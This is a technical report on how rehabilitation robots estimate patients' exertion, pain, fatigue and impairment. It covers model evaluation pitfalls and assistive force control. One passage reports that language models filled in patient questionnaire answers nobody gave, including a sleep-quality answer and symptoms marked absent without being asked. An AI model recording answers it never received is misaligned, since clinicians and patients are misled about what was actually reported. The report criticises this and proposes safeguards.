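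The best scale depends on how much language the patient has. *Neuropathic Symptoms and Frequency of Chronic Pain in an International Online Sample*, a 2025 study, cites evidence that stroke survivors who can communicate preferred a 0-to-10 pain rating to faces or a line. For *Measuring affective symptoms of depression in aphasia* (2026), researchers asked people with aphasia, their care partners and speech therapists about a tool for repeated self-reports. They preferred faces, with no more than five on the scale. Most disliked sliders, and they found scales that mix words, numbers and pictures confusing. Research summarised in *Self-Perception of Physical Function Contributes to Participation in Cognitively- and Physically-Demanding Activities* found that showing key words while speaking them also helps, as do larger type and wider spacing.

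Patients with unilateral spatial neglect may not notice one end of a horizontal scale. A vertical scale avoids this problem if it is placed on the side they attend to.

Some people cannot give a reliable answer in any format. *Use of analgesics in acute stroke patients with inability to self-report pain* describes inconsistent pain assessment in such patients and cites a recommended order of methods. Staff should try self-report first, then look for likely causes of pain, watch the patient's behaviour, ask someone who knows the patient, and finally see whether a painkiller helps. A robot can ask about pain, but it should not treat silence as a report of no pain. It can also watch for a limb that pulls away, but the remaining steps need a person.

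### The cardiac rehabilitation study in Bogotá

A heart clinic in Bogotá used questions and sensors together for two and a half years. *Personalised Socially Assistive Robot for Cardiac Rehabilitation* (Irfan, Céspedes and colleagues, 2022) reports on outpatients who came for treadmill training, ideally twice a week for 18 weeks. In ordinary sessions, staff look after groups of around 20 people, measuring each patient's heart rate by hand and asking for a Borg rating every five to seven minutes, so a dangerous heart rate can go unnoticed in between.

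Each participant wore a heart-rate strap. A laser range finder measured walking speed, step length and cadence, and a motion sensor on the treadmill measured its slope. A tablet camera checked whether the patient was looking ahead, since looking down on a treadmill can cause dizziness and falls.

The control group had only these sensors and the tablet. Two other groups also had NAO, a small humanoid robot that stood in front of the treadmill, gave encouragement and corrected posture. One of these groups had a personalised version that tried to recognise each patient, addressed them by name, commented on missed sessions and compared the day's training with the previous session.

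The robot asked for a Borg rating every seven minutes. Treadmill training lasted 15 to 20 minutes, so it collected about two ratings a session. The strap measured heart rate throughout. Therapists set a warning threshold at the start of each session. If the patient's heart rate went above it, the robot asked whether the patient felt fine or needed help. Above a second, critical threshold, the robot called a doctor without asking the patient first. Patients could also call for help.

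The researchers recruited 43 patients, and 26 finished: 9 in the control group, 11 with the standard robot and 6 with the personalised one. Nine of the others dropped out, and eight stopped for reasons such as illness, funding or the Covid-19 pandemic.

Exertion ratings mostly stayed between 6 and 13, which the clinic considers safe, but heart-rate warnings and calls for the doctor occurred throughout the programme. The ratings may have missed short peaks between questions, or patients may have rated their exertion too low, as the older patients in Büsching and Schmid's interviews did. The thresholds may also have been stricter than necessary, and some readings may have been wrong, since the sensors sometimes failed. The study cannot separate these explanations, but it shows why a critical heart rate should trigger a call whatever the patient answers, because a robot that relied on the ratings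 would have treated most of these sessions as uneventful.

The software identified patients by combining face recognition with estimates of age, height and gender and with the time of the appointment. It correctly identified 38% of known patients, compared with 93.2% of people in an earlier four-week study with 14 participants. Face recognition was the main problem because it mistook most returning patients for new ones. Patients confirmed their identity on the tablet each time, so they could correct the robot. They enjoyed being recognised, but they rated the personalised robot less useful than other patients rated the standard one, which the researchers attribute to the recognition failures. A robot that stores personal heart-rate limits should load them only after the patient has confirmed their identity.

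The comparison between the groups is hard to interpret. The personalised group started in October 2019, more than two years after the other two, when the staff already knew the system. Its members also trained on a faster and steeper treadmill from the first six sessions onwards, before personalised feedback had much time to make them fitter. Irfan and colleagues suggest that clinicians set harder sessions because they had come to trust the monitoring, or that these patients were fitter to begin with.

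The groups differed in other ways too. More than half of the patients who finished with the standard robot were obese, compared with none in the other groups. Of the 26 patients who finished, 25 were men. Heart fitness is often measured by how far the heart rate falls in the minute after exercise. Between the first six sessions and the last six, this fall, relative to resting heart rate, grew by 68% in the control group, 136% with the standard robot and 110% with the personalised one. These results suggest that having a robot there has some benefit, but they don't support personalisation.

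The study also excluded people whose cognitive, visual or hearing impairments might have stopped them from using the system. Many stroke patients would not have qualified, so the results give little evidence of how well a Borg question works for them.

### Turning spoken answers into exertion scores

Patients rarely answer "how was that?" with a number. Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy*, used a language model to turn spoken answers into scores on the CR10 scale. Their humanoid robot led shoulder exercises and asked a version of "How did you find that exercise?" after every three sets. Thirty-three clinicians, mostly physiotherapists and occupational therapists, played patients of different abilities and gave 345 answers.

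A physiotherapist with eight years of experience scored a third of the answers. The researchers then gave GPT-4 an explanation of the scale and 12 scored examples, and had it score the answers. "That felt fine" scored 3, "That was a little difficult" scored 4, and "Still painful and I could do with a drink" scored 7.

GPT-4's score was within one point of the physiotherapist's for 94% of answers and matched it exactly for 48%. Its average was 3.64, compared with 3.06 for the physiotherapist. If both averages cover the same answers, nearly all the errors must have been upward. The one-point errors, on 46% of answers, could raise the average by at most 0.46, so the larger errors on the remaining 6% must account for the rest of the 0.58 gap. A consistent error is fairly easy to correct, and scores that are too high at least make the robot cautious. But they also make training too easy, because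 the exercise policy in this project aims for a score of 3.

The 94% is less impressive than it sounds because the average was near 3. Many of the answers probably deserved a 2, 3 or 4, and a program that gave every answer a 3 would be within one point on all of those. The researchers could test this by reporting accuracy separately for answers that the physiotherapist scored 6 or above, where a mistake could do harm.

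The third example also mixes pain with effort. The robot would interpret a 7 as a very hard exercise and might respond with fewer repetitions, but a sore shoulder could need a different movement or none. Extracting a pain report and an exertion score separately is safer. Bettosi and colleagues warn that perceived exertion is unreliable as the only measure of difficulty, and they also had trouble with irrelevant answers and the microphone. Clinics can also be noisy, and the one in Bogotá plays loud music to motivate patients.

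The sound of a person's voice can also indicate exertion. Islambouli and colleagues trained a small neural network on 559 recordings from their cyclists, and it separated high exertion from lower levels with 92.5% accuracy in people it had not been trained on. The cyclists were all healthy and all read the same text. Such a program could misclassify slurred or halting speech after a stroke as breathlessness.

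### What newer language models have changed

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably match the physiotherapist more often. No model can reach 100% if two physiotherapists would score the same sentence differently. The study used only one expert, so it could not measure how often that happens.

More importantly, newer models can hold the whole conversation. *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (Fraile Navarro and Peleg, 2026) used GPT-5 to collect answers to a 41-item back pain questionnaire. The program discusses a topic, fills in several items from one reply, and shows the patient what it has recorded. It marks an answer green if its confidence is high, amber if it is less certain, and red if it could not work out the answer. A coaching robot could check its record aloud by saying, "I've put that down as a four, somewhat hard.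 Is that right?"

Fluent conversation can hide mistakes. One user swapped her height and weight, entering 59 cm and 165 kg, and the program accepted the figures. A one-line range check would have caught this. In another conversation, the program filled in an answer about sleep quality that the user had not given.

In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), the language model recorded answers on topics that nobody had raised, and did so 2.5 times as often per session as clinicians. In all of these answers the model marked a characteristic as absent, and 95% were correct. A therapy robot that did this could record "no shoulder pain" for someone it never asked. Developers can prevent this by requiring the model to quote the words that support each answer, and to record "not asked" when there are none.

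Estimated questionnaire scores can match people's own scores on average and still be unreliable for individuals. In *ConvScale* (2026), a language model interviewed people and estimated their scores from the conversation. On average, these did not differ significantly from the scores people gave themselves, but the two sets agreed only moderately, and the questionnaire items did not group together as they were designed to.

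Fraile Navarro and Peleg also found that prompts written for GPT-4o needed retuning for GPT-5, so they kept the program on one dated version of the model. In a robot, an unannounced model update could raise every patient's exertion score, and the log would look as if they had all become tired. The developer should test each new model on the same set of expert-labelled answers before switching to it.

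### When the answer and the sensor disagree

A robot can only detect a disagreement between a patient's answers and its sensor readings if it has learned which answers and readings usually occur together for that patient. Suppose a patient has rated her exertion 11 or 12 on the Borg scale at 105 beats a minute in ten earlier sessions. If she rates it 15 at the same heart rate today, neither number is alarming, but the combination is unusual for her.

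For a patient on beta-blockers, a rating of effort may be a better guide than heart rate, which the drug can keep low even during hard work. In *Effect of β-blockade on measures and reproducibility of heart rate, oxygen uptake* (Mitchell, Davison and colleagues, 2025), 13 healthy young adults took a beta-blocker on one day and a placebo on another, and adjusted a treadmill until the effort felt like a 13 or a 15. On the drug, their heart rates were about 36 beats a minute lower at the same ratings, but they used a similar share of their maximum oxygen uptake, so their ratings still followed how hard their bodies were working. The evidence is limited because the participants were healthy and took only one dose, but *Exercise intensity prescription in cardiovascular rehabilitation*, a review, also supports using ratings when a beta-blocker, a pacemaker or an irregular heartbeat makes heart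 rate a poor guide.

The table gives a rule for each common conflict. Most rules follow the more worrying of the two sources, because an unnecessary rest takes only a minute and a missed warning can do much more harm.

| The patient reports | The sensors show | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | High heart rate | Ease off, check the strap, and ask about chest pain, dizziness and breathlessness. Above the critical threshold, call staff whatever the answer. |
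| Hard | Normal heart rate | Accept the rating and ease off. Ask whether a muscle or joint is the problem, and have staff check for beta-blockers, a pacemaker or an irregular heartbeat. |
| Pain | Normal readings | Stop the movement, ask where it hurts and tell the therapist. |
| No pain | The limb pulls away or force changes suddenly | Stop, then ask about the specific joint. Call someone if the patient cannot answer reliably. |
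| Easy | Reaches getting slower or shorter | Check the straps and sensors, offer a rest, then ask for an unassisted test movement. |
| Hard | The robot is doing most of the work | Keep the help for now and ask for an unassisted test movement. |
| Unwilling to continue | No sign of fatigue | Stop and ask why. |
| Nothing, or an unclear answer | Any reading | Ask again in another format. If that fails, record the answer as missing and do not make the exercise harder. |

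A patient who says "hard" while the robot does most of the work may be slacking, or may have an arm so weak that great effort produces almost no force. In the second case, reducing the help would make the exercise even harder for someone who is already trying. If the patient moves much better without assistance than with it, slacking is the more likely explanation.

If the robot always followed the more worrying source, a patient with a noisy heart-rate strap, or one who rates every exercise as hard, would end up with sessions too easy to help recovery. A single conflict should therefore change only the current set. If the same conflict recurs over several sessions, the therapist should check the sensor and the threshold and go through the rating scale with the patient again. The log should keep the original answer and reading side by side, because the therapist could not see the conflict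 in a single blended score.

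## Inferring the patient's condition

A patient's answer and her heart rate are both evidence about her condition, even when they conflict, but neither measures it directly. To infer it, the developer computes features, summary numbers such as peak hand speed or average heart rate over a minute, and a model turns them into a state or a score. To train and test the model, the developer also needs a reference label, the answer that counts as correct for each recording. Many weak results start with problems in these labels. For example, if two therapists disagree about whether a patient leaned too far, no model can match both of their labels.

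### Momentary states

Fatigue, engagement and pain can change within minutes, but labels for them are infrequent. Suppose a patient rates her tiredness 7 out of 10 after a four-minute set. If the developer applies that rating to every second of the set, the model learns to rate her first, fresh repetitions a 7 too.

Fatigue is probably the easiest of the three to estimate. Typical features are slower or shorter reaches, a rising heart rate, and a drop in the main frequency of the EMG as the muscle tires. The 96% from muscle vibrations and the 92.5% from voice recordings are good by recent standards, but neither figure is based on patients' own reports of how tired they felt.

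Researchers have no agreed way to label engagement. They may use a questionnaire, or assume that a harder task engages people more. Novak and colleagues' figure of 82% to 89% is for how patients were coping with an exercise, which is related to engagement but not the same. *Socially interactive agents for robotic neurorehabilitation training* (Arora, Prajod and colleagues, 2024) presents a virtual coach that uses software to estimate emotion (affective computing), but only as a proof of concept.

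Pain has the clearest label, the patient's own report, and the poorest estimates, with an F1 of 0.539 at best in the earlier test.

### Lasting impairment

Impairment changes over weeks, so a clinician has time to label it carefully. Much recent work concerns compensation, in which the patient uses another part of the body to make up for the weak arm, for instance by leaning forward instead of straightening the elbow. Leaning lets the patient reach a cup, but it can become a habit and deprive the arm of practice.

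A small lean with a bent elbow is compensatory, but anyone would lean to reach a cup that is too far away for a straight arm. Gabler, Lhoste and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Real-Time Detection of Compensatory Trunk Movements*, wrote this distinction into their labelling rules and therefore used two motion sensors, one on the wrist and one on the trunk. Ten healthy students performed 38 everyday tasks freely, in an elbow brace and against a resistance band, with the order of these conditions varied. A boosted decision tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, classified each half-second of movement.

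Cameras are the main alternative. Unger, Kühnis and colleagues (2025), in *Using deep learning to detect upper limb compensation in individuals post-stroke*, used ordinary webcams to film stroke patients drinking from a cup. They trained neural networks on joint positions from the video and a simpler model on features such as elbow angle. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Convolutional Long Short-Term Memory Attention Network for Post-Stroke Compensatory Movement Detection*, used three depth cameras and a neural network that tracks 20 joints over time.

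Other systems estimate clinical scores. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of Fugl–Meyer Assessment Upper-Extremity Sub-Scores*, attached four motion sensors to the arm and trunk and recorded seven movements in about ten minutes. Their neural network estimates the total score and separate scores for shoulder and elbow, wrist, hand, and coordination, because patients with the same total may need different training. *Automated EMG-Based Classification of Upper Extremity Motor Impairment Levels in Subacute Stroke* addresses a simpler task with a linear model that uses muscle signals to classify patients as above or below a cut-off score.

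Several of these studies report AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Target and study | Reference label | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk compensation, Gabler and colleagues | Video labels by one researcher per data set | 10 healthy people; 4 patients | AUC above 0.93 in healthy people, about 0.78 in patients |
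| Shoulder compensation, Unger and colleagues | Therapists' video labels | 13 stroke patients | 92% to 95% accuracy on familiar patients, at most 70% on new ones |
| Three kinds of compensation, Fan and colleagues | Two clinicians' agreed judgement | 15 stroke patients | 85.8% accuracy |
| Fugl-Meyer arm score, Liu, Lu and colleagues | One therapist's scores | 11 stroke patients, 4 healthy people | Typical error 6.8% of the scoring range |
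| Fugl-Meyer above 33 or 44, from EMG | Clinical scores | 25 stroke patients | AUC 0.90 and 0.98 |

The Fugl-Meyer score is an imperfect label. *Sensor-Based Classification of Post-Stroke Motor Impairment Using Fugl-Meyer Lower Extremity Scores* describes agreement between raters as excellent but the assessment as somewhat subjective. *Phase-specific multimodal biomarkers enable explainable assessment of upper limb dysfunction* adds that the test's set movements do not reflect how people use their arms in daily life. Averaging several raters' scores gives a steadier label. In one depth-camera study summarised in *Advancements in markerless motion capture systems for upper limb functional assessment*, the automated score did as well as the average of 3.4 human assessments.

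### Splitting the data by patient

The two figures for Unger and colleagues come from the same recordings. Their neural network scored 92% to 95% when trained on some of a patient's drinking movements and tested on others from the same patient. It scored about 50%, no better than chance, on patients absent from the training data. Hand-designed features did better on new patients, at up to 63% with a webcam alone. The 70% in the table also required a laboratory motion-capture system to time the phases of the movement.

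*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* explains the gap with four imaginary people. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres a second, and the two with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each contributes ten recordings. If the developer splits the data by recording, every test recording has nine near-copies in the training data, and the model scores 100% by recognising whose recording it is. If the developer instead tests the model on one person at a time and trains it only on the others, accuracy falls to about 50%, because walking speed doesn't separate the two groups.

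The same happens with real data. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) changed only how the data were split. For detecting Parkinson's disease in 195 voice recordings from 32 people, AUC was 0.89 when they split by recording and 0.69 when they split by person. They also tried to estimate severity from 5,875 recordings of 42 patients. Splitting by recording suggested that the model had a little skill, but its average error for new patients was 9.1 points, slightly worse than the 8.9 from predicting the average score for everyone. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, a program trained only to tell people apart reproduced every depression diagnosis once the researchers looked up each person's diagnosis.

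Overlapping time windows cause the same problem. Each half-second window in Gabler and colleagues' data shares three quarters of its data with the next, so a random split would put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. They avoided this by holding out one person at a time. Fan and colleagues report an 8:2 split but don't say whether they kept each patient's recordings together. Three cameras filmed 15 patients doing six repetitions of each of three movements, which makes 810 clips, and the published accuracies are consistent with a test set of exactly a fifth of these, or 162. The test set could be all the clips from three patients or a random fifth of the total. If it was random, the training data probably included some of the same repetitions filmed from another angle.

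Choosing features before splitting the data also leaks information from the test set into training. From 22,277 measurements of gene activity in the blood of 59 people, Datta and Miranda Soberanis picked the 50 that best separated patients from healthy people. The AUC was 0.998 when they used everyone's data to pick them, but 0.711 when they used only the training data. They also found that GroupKFold, a popular splitting tool, produces the same splits however the user shuffles the rows, so ten "repeats" may all be the same test.

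Training and testing a model on the same patient is reasonable if the robot will have labelled recordings of that patient. A therapist then has to label some of each new patient's movements, and the test recordings should come from a later day than the training recordings. Part of Unger and colleagues' within-patient accuracy may come from telling the two arms apart, since every recording of the less affected arm was labelled "no compensation".

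Even when the data are properly split, a model's accuracy in healthy people is a poor guide to its accuracy in patients. Nicora, Pe and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of AI/ML applications in multi-domain robotic rehabilitation*, cite a grasp recogniser that detected 91% of grasps in ten healthy people and 75% in eight stroke patients.

### Rules and stored medical knowledge

Learned models need data from many patients, and most of these studies had fewer than 30. A program can instead check movements against a therapist's rules, which need no training data and can be used from the first session. For example, a therapist can specify that the wrist should rise above the top of the spine in a drinking movement. If the patient's movement breaks the rule, the robot can tell them what was wrong.

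A knowledge-based model stores medical concepts and the links between them, so that a program can derive conclusions that were not entered individually. *Personalizing Care Through Robotic Assistance and Clinical Supervision* describes one built on the World Health Organization's classification of functioning, which grades abilities such as memory, attention and hearing from 0 (no impairment) to 4 (full impairment). A robot called ASTRO gave a 30-point cognitive screening test to eight residents of a care facility, aged 82 on average, while a clinician controlled the robot through a web page. The software converted the answers into grades; for example, it graded memory from the recall, counting and spelling items. It then ranked ten further cognitive tests by how well they matched each person's impairments.

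The two residents with nearly full marks got few suggestions. The two with the lowest scores, 12 and 15, also got relatively few, because their condition was already clear. The clinician who reviewed the results approved all eight profiles, but this was only a check of plausibility, since nobody compared the grades with an independent assessment.

Some of the links are also questionable. The software inferred poor hearing or sight from how often the robot had to repeat itself, and responded with louder speech and larger print. It would have responded the same way to a resident who had lost concentration. However, a clinician can find and change that link in a knowledge-based model, which is much harder in a neural network.

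### A hybrid tuned to each patient

*Design, development, and evaluation of an interactive personalized social robot* (Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues, 2023) describes a coaching robot that combines a neural network with rules to assess three arm exercises recorded by a depth camera. It judges whether the patient reached the target, moved smoothly and avoided compensatory movements. Fifteen stroke survivors, with Fugl-Meyer scores averaging 37, performed ten repetitions of each exercise with each arm. Two therapists labelled the videos, and the more experienced therapist's labels served as the reference.

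Therapists supplied the 15 rules. One rule counted a shoulder that moved more than 15% from its starting position as compensation. But some patients' shoulders moved about 20% even in movements that the therapist had labelled normal, so the rule wrongly flagged those movements. The researchers therefore had the program replace the general thresholds with personal ones. The program measures each feature while the patient exercises with her better arm, and sets the threshold two or three standard deviations above the average.

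The hybrid then takes a weighted average of the two scores:

P = (w₁ · P₁ + w₂ · P₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

P₁ is the network's score for a correct movement and P₂ is the rules' score. Each is weighted by the F1 score that the network or the rules achieved earlier. With weights of 0.79 and 0.80, a network score of 0.4 and a rule score of 0.7 give a weighted average of 0.55.

The researchers tested each patient with a network trained on the other 14. The table gives the average F1.

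| Model | Before tuning to the patient | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Hybrid | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Agreement between the two therapists was 0.78 on the same measure. Tuning the network made it worse, perhaps because the new patient's data contained only normal movements, which biased the network towards classifying everything as normal. The tuned hybrid's lead over the untuned network and the tuned rules was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues chose the network sizes and thresholds that scored best on the test patients, so 0.82 is probably a little high. The clearest finding is that personal thresholds greatly improve the rules.

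The "real-world" score of 0.81 comes from ten healthy people who watched a video of a stroke survivor and acted out the compensation, because the Covid-19 pandemic prevented a study with patients. The test left out smoothness, which is hard to fake, and a researcher signalled the start of each movement. The hybrid without tuning scored 0.65 on the same people. The difference is good evidence that tuning carries over to new people in live use, but the test is not evidence of accuracy in patients.

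The better arm is a convenient baseline, though arthritis or an old injury in that arm would distort the thresholds. *Modeling Personalized Difficulty of Rehabilitation Exercises Using Causal Trees* (2025) instead uses ten people without stroke as the baseline for modeling how hard each reach was for each of 15 stroke survivors.

### Whether one patient's change is real

Liu, Lu and colleagues' typical error of 6.8% equals about 4.5 points if it refers to the full 66-point scale. Their participants' scores ranged from 14 to 66, with a standard deviation of 17, so the estimates would explain about 93% of the variation between people. Among patients who all score between 30 and 40, the same error would be larger than most of the differences between them, and the estimates would be almost useless for ranking them. A high correlation in a mixed group is therefore little evidence that the estimate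 for one person is precise.

Measurement error is the amount by which a score varies when the patient's condition has not changed. Researchers usually express it as the standard error of measurement (SEM), the standard deviation of repeated scores from a stable patient. The minimal detectable change (MDC) is the smallest difference between two tests that is unlikely to be measurement error alone:

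MDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

The factor 1.96 sets the confidence at 95%, and √2 accounts for the error in both tests. With an SEM of 4.5 points, the MDC is about 12 points. If the software scores a patient at 38 in March and 45 in May, she may not have improved.

The true figure could be lower. If the software always scores a particular patient 4 points too high, that error cancels when the robot compares her with herself. Testing stable patients twice, a few days apart, would separate constant errors from random ones. Averaging three tests before and three after also lowers the MDC to about 7 points, provided the errors are independent.

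Averaging over a group reduces random error. If 100 patients each improve by 3 points, the random error in the average change is only about 0.6 points, so the improvement is clear. A study can therefore correctly report that its software tracks recovery in a group, even though a therapist using the same software cannot tell whether a particular patient has recovered.

### Warning signs and false alarms

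Some conditions, such as a fall, chest pain or a sudden loss of strength, need a clinician at once. They are rare, so data on them is hard to collect, and developers sometimes stage them instead.

*OWLS* (Zheng and Jumadinova, 2016) describes a care-monitoring system that combined two wheeled robots, each with a depth camera, with worn movement and temperature sensors. The software used reinforcement learning to choose whether to send a routine report, notify a caregiver, notify a doctor or declare an emergency. In a one-hour test, one of the two researchers wore the sensors and imitated sitting, walking, running and falling, using an ice pack and a heat wrap to change the temperature reading. The full system was 93% to 100% accurate, depending on the category, compared with 87% to 95% for the worn sensors alone.

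The sensors took a reading every second, but even 3,600 readings cover only one healthy person, who knew what the system was looking for. An ice pack also doesn't produce the other signs of illness. The 100% detection rate for emergencies means little without the number of events. If the system had caught ten staged emergencies out of ten, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 74%. The study shows that the parts worked together, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they would catch a real emergency.

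A well-tested alarm can also be wrong most of the times it sounds if the condition is rare. Suppose the condition occurs in 2% of sessions, and the alarm sounds in 90% of those sessions (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 95% of the others (its specificity). The condition would then be present in only about 27% of the sessions in which the alarm sounds.

| In 1,000 sessions | Alarm | No alarm |
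|---|---|---|
| Condition present (20) | 18 | 2 |
| Condition absent (980) | 49 | 931 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (27%) are real. Overall accuracy is 94.9%, lower than the 98% a robot would achieve by never raising an alarm. Developers should therefore report sensitivity, specificity and the expected number of false alarms per week, not just accuracy.

Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to about 10, and nearly two thirds of the alarms would be real. A second check can have a similar effect. If a follow-up question confirms 90% of the real alarms and 20% of the false ones, about 16 real and 10 false alarms remain, and the robot misses two more cases. This assumes that errors in the patient's answers are independent of the sensor's errors. For a possible heart attack, missing two more cases is too dangerous, so the robot should call for help before asking the follow-up question.

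### Differences between patient groups

Average accuracy can hide poor estimates for a particular group. With webcam features and laboratory timing, Unger and colleagues' model found 64% of compensatory movements in new patients, but only 30% when the researchers restricted the data to pronounced compensation. They had expected this restriction to improve detection. Only five patients compensated that strongly, too few for the model to learn the different ways people compensate.

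These studies include few women. Lee and colleagues had two among 15 survivors, too few to give a reliable sensitivity figure for women, and all four of Gabler and colleagues' patients were men. Researchers also leave out patients who would be difficult to test. Fan and colleagues excluded people with marked cognitive impairment, Liu, Lu and colleagues excluded those with severe language loss, and Unger and colleagues required participants to be able to grasp a cup. The data therefore lack patients who cannot answer the robot's questions, who depend most on its sensors.

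Developers should report the number of people, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate for each patient group, including groups by sex, age, severity and affected side. Accuracy alone can hide differences in risk. If a model misses ten warning signs in one group and raises ten false alarms in another of the same size, it is equally accurate for both, but the first group is at greater risk. Personal thresholds like Lee and colleagues' may narrow such gaps, but nobody has tested this in a large enough study.

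### Uncertainty and abstaining

Models often output scores that look like probabilities but aren't calibrated. If a model is calibrated, the patient is tired in, for example, about 70% of the sessions to which it gives a 70% probability of fatigue. A developer can check this by grouping predictions into probability bands and comparing the average prediction in each band with the share of its sessions labelled as fatigued.

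A classifier can rank movements well without being well calibrated. In Gabler and colleagues' patients, compensatory movements still tended to score higher than normal ones (AUC 0.78), but performance at any fixed cut-off was lower and varied from patient to patient. A robot that corrects posture needs a cut-off, so it would have to adjust it for each person.

Another error arises because developers often train on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, as Unger and colleagues did, which makes the model overestimate the probability of rare conditions. If such a model gives a probability of 80%, the odds are 4 to 1. If the condition occurs in only 2% of sessions, the developer can correct the estimate by multiplying those odds by the condition's real odds, about 0.02 to 1. The result is about 0.08 to 1, a probability of roughly 8%. This correction requires that someone has measured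 how common the condition is among the robot's users.

The robot should also be able to withhold an estimate, for example when the signal is poor, the probability is near the cut-off, or the patient is unlike anyone in the training data, such as someone with a Fugl-Meyer score of 8 when the lowest in training was 14. It can then ask for another repetition or refer the question to the therapist, but it must not record the missing estimate as a normal result.

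A model can raise its accuracy by abstaining on difficult cases, so studies should report the share of abstentions alongside the accuracy for each group. *From Biosignals to Bedside*, a 2026 review, similarly recommends that developers of worn sensors report how much of the data was unusable, how results varied between users and what the system does when signal quality is poor.

### Estimate and diagnosis

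To diagnose a patient, a clinician considers the alternatives and identifies the disease or injury behind the symptoms. The models in this section do something narrower. For example, a classifier trained on the voices of people with Parkinson's disease and healthy people can only sort a new voice into whichever group it resembles more. It will put someone who is hoarse from a cold into one of the two groups, even though they belong to neither.

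The care-facility robot turned screening answers into a profile and proposed further tests, but left the interpretation to a clinician. A therapy robot can likewise say "Your reaches were about a third shorter than on Monday", which a therapist can check, rather than "your arm is getting worse", which could be wrong if a strap was loose. Software that names a disease may also fall under stricter medical-device rules. If the weak arm suddenly loses strength, the robot should report the change and call someone immediately, without waiting to work out whether the cause is another stroke.

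## Adjusting physical assistance during a movement

A fatigue estimate that needs a minute of data comes too late for a reach that lasts three seconds. While the arm is moving, a contact robot relies mainly on the distance between where the hand is and where it should be, which it can measure immediately. This distance alone doesn't show why a hand is lagging. The patient may be too weak to keep up, letting the robot do the work, or reaching for a different spot.

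### The robot as a spring and damper

Most contact robots use impedance control. The software moves an invisible target point along the intended path, and the motors act as if a spring and a damper (the part that stops a car bouncing on its suspension) joined the patient's hand to that point:

F = K · (x_target − x) + B · (v_target − v)

F is the force on the hand, x is the hand's position and v is its speed. The stiffness, K, sets how hard the spring pulls for each metre of error, and the damping, B, sets how strongly the robot reacts to a difference in speed. If K is 200 newtons per metre and B is 20 newtons for each metre per second, then when the hand is 5 cm behind the target and moving 0.1 metres per second too slowly, the spring pulls with 10 newtons and the damper adds 2. A patient who keeps up with the target feels almost no force.

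In 2004 Buerger, Palazzolo and colleagues at MIT wrote that a robot for arm training at a table needs a stiffness adjustable from 0 to 2,000 newtons per metre, a steady force of about 45 newtons and very little friction. Low stiffness mattered to them because patients have to move the robot easily and see the result of their own attempts. A robot that lifts the arm needs heavier machinery, which is harder for patients to move. The group's vertical unit had about 10 newtons of friction and felt like a 5.5 kg mass. In theory, feeding the measured force back to the motor would cut both to a sixth, but too much of this feedback can make a robot unstable.

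Springs also support the arm's weight poorly, because they push up only once the arm has sunk below the target. Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008) calculated this effect for their own robot in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*. Lifting a patient's relaxed arm took about 40 newtons, so the robot's soft spring, with a stiffness of 109 newtons per metre, would leave the arm 37 cm too low. A spring of 2,000 newtons per metre would reduce this to 2 cm, but it would also move the arm along the path regardless of what the patient did. The usual solution is to keep the spring soft and add a separate assistance force that the software adjusts to the patient.

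Developers may base the arm's target path on a mathematically smooth curve, a recording made while a therapist guides the arm, or the mirrored movement of the better arm. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* reports no rigorous evidence that copying a healthy person's path is best for recovery.

### How the assistance force settles

The update rule from the start of the report can set the assistance force:

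next force = f × current force + g × error

If f = 0.9, g = 20 newtons per metre, and the hand ends every movement 2 cm low, the error adds 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 newtons each time, while forgetting removes a tenth of the current force. The help settles at 4 newtons, where a tenth of the force equals the 0.4 newtons added. With f = 1, no force is removed, so the help grows by 0.4 newtons per movement for as long as the error lasts.

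| Movements | Help with f = 0.9 | Help with f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 N | 0.4 N |
| 10 | 2.6 N | 4 N |
| 20 | 3.5 N | 8 N |
| 100 | 4.0 N | 40 N |

Assuming a constant error is a simplification, since more help normally reduces the error. But with f = 1, the help keeps growing until the error is gone, and it decreases only if the hand overshoots.

Because of forgetting, the robot can keep helping only if some error remains, and its help settles at g × error / (1 − f). With these settings, 40 newtons of help would require a lasting error of 20 cm, so they would be useless to someone who cannot lift her arm at all. Setting f to 0.98 and g to 40 would reduce the error to 2 cm, but the robot would then withdraw its help more slowly, taking about 34 error-free movements to halve the force, compared with 7 when f is 0.9.

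### The clinical origin in MIT-MANUS

Rules of this kind reached patients through the MIT-MANUS robot. In its early trials, the amount of help depended only on how closely the patient followed the path. In the early 2000s, Hermano Krebs, Neville Hogan and their colleagues at MIT added a performance-based method, in which the patient has to start the movement. Once her hand passes a set speed, the robot starts guiding it along a virtual channel with a back wall that moves towards the target. She can move ahead of the wall, but if she falls behind, it pushes her along. The software then adjusts the stiffness and the time allowed for the reach to give weaker patients an easier task.

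A session has 20 games. After every fifth game, the screen shows four bars for how well the patient started the movement, moved towards the target, kept to a straight line and reached the end. Buerger and colleagues call the results a substantial improvement on the original robot therapy. But they compared their patients with records of earlier patients, so differences between the groups could explain some of the improvement.

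This method has two weak points. It uses f = 1, so the help has no built-in tendency to fade. A patient can also trigger the help with a quick movement and then let the robot carry her arm the rest of the way, which Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer call "riding" the robot.

### Slacking

Slacking is a patient's tendency, not necessarily deliberate, to reduce effort when the robot supplies it. Wolbrecht and colleagues cite experiments in which the healthy motor system adjusted its effort much as the robot adjusts its assistance, increasing it after an error and gradually reducing it when movements went well.

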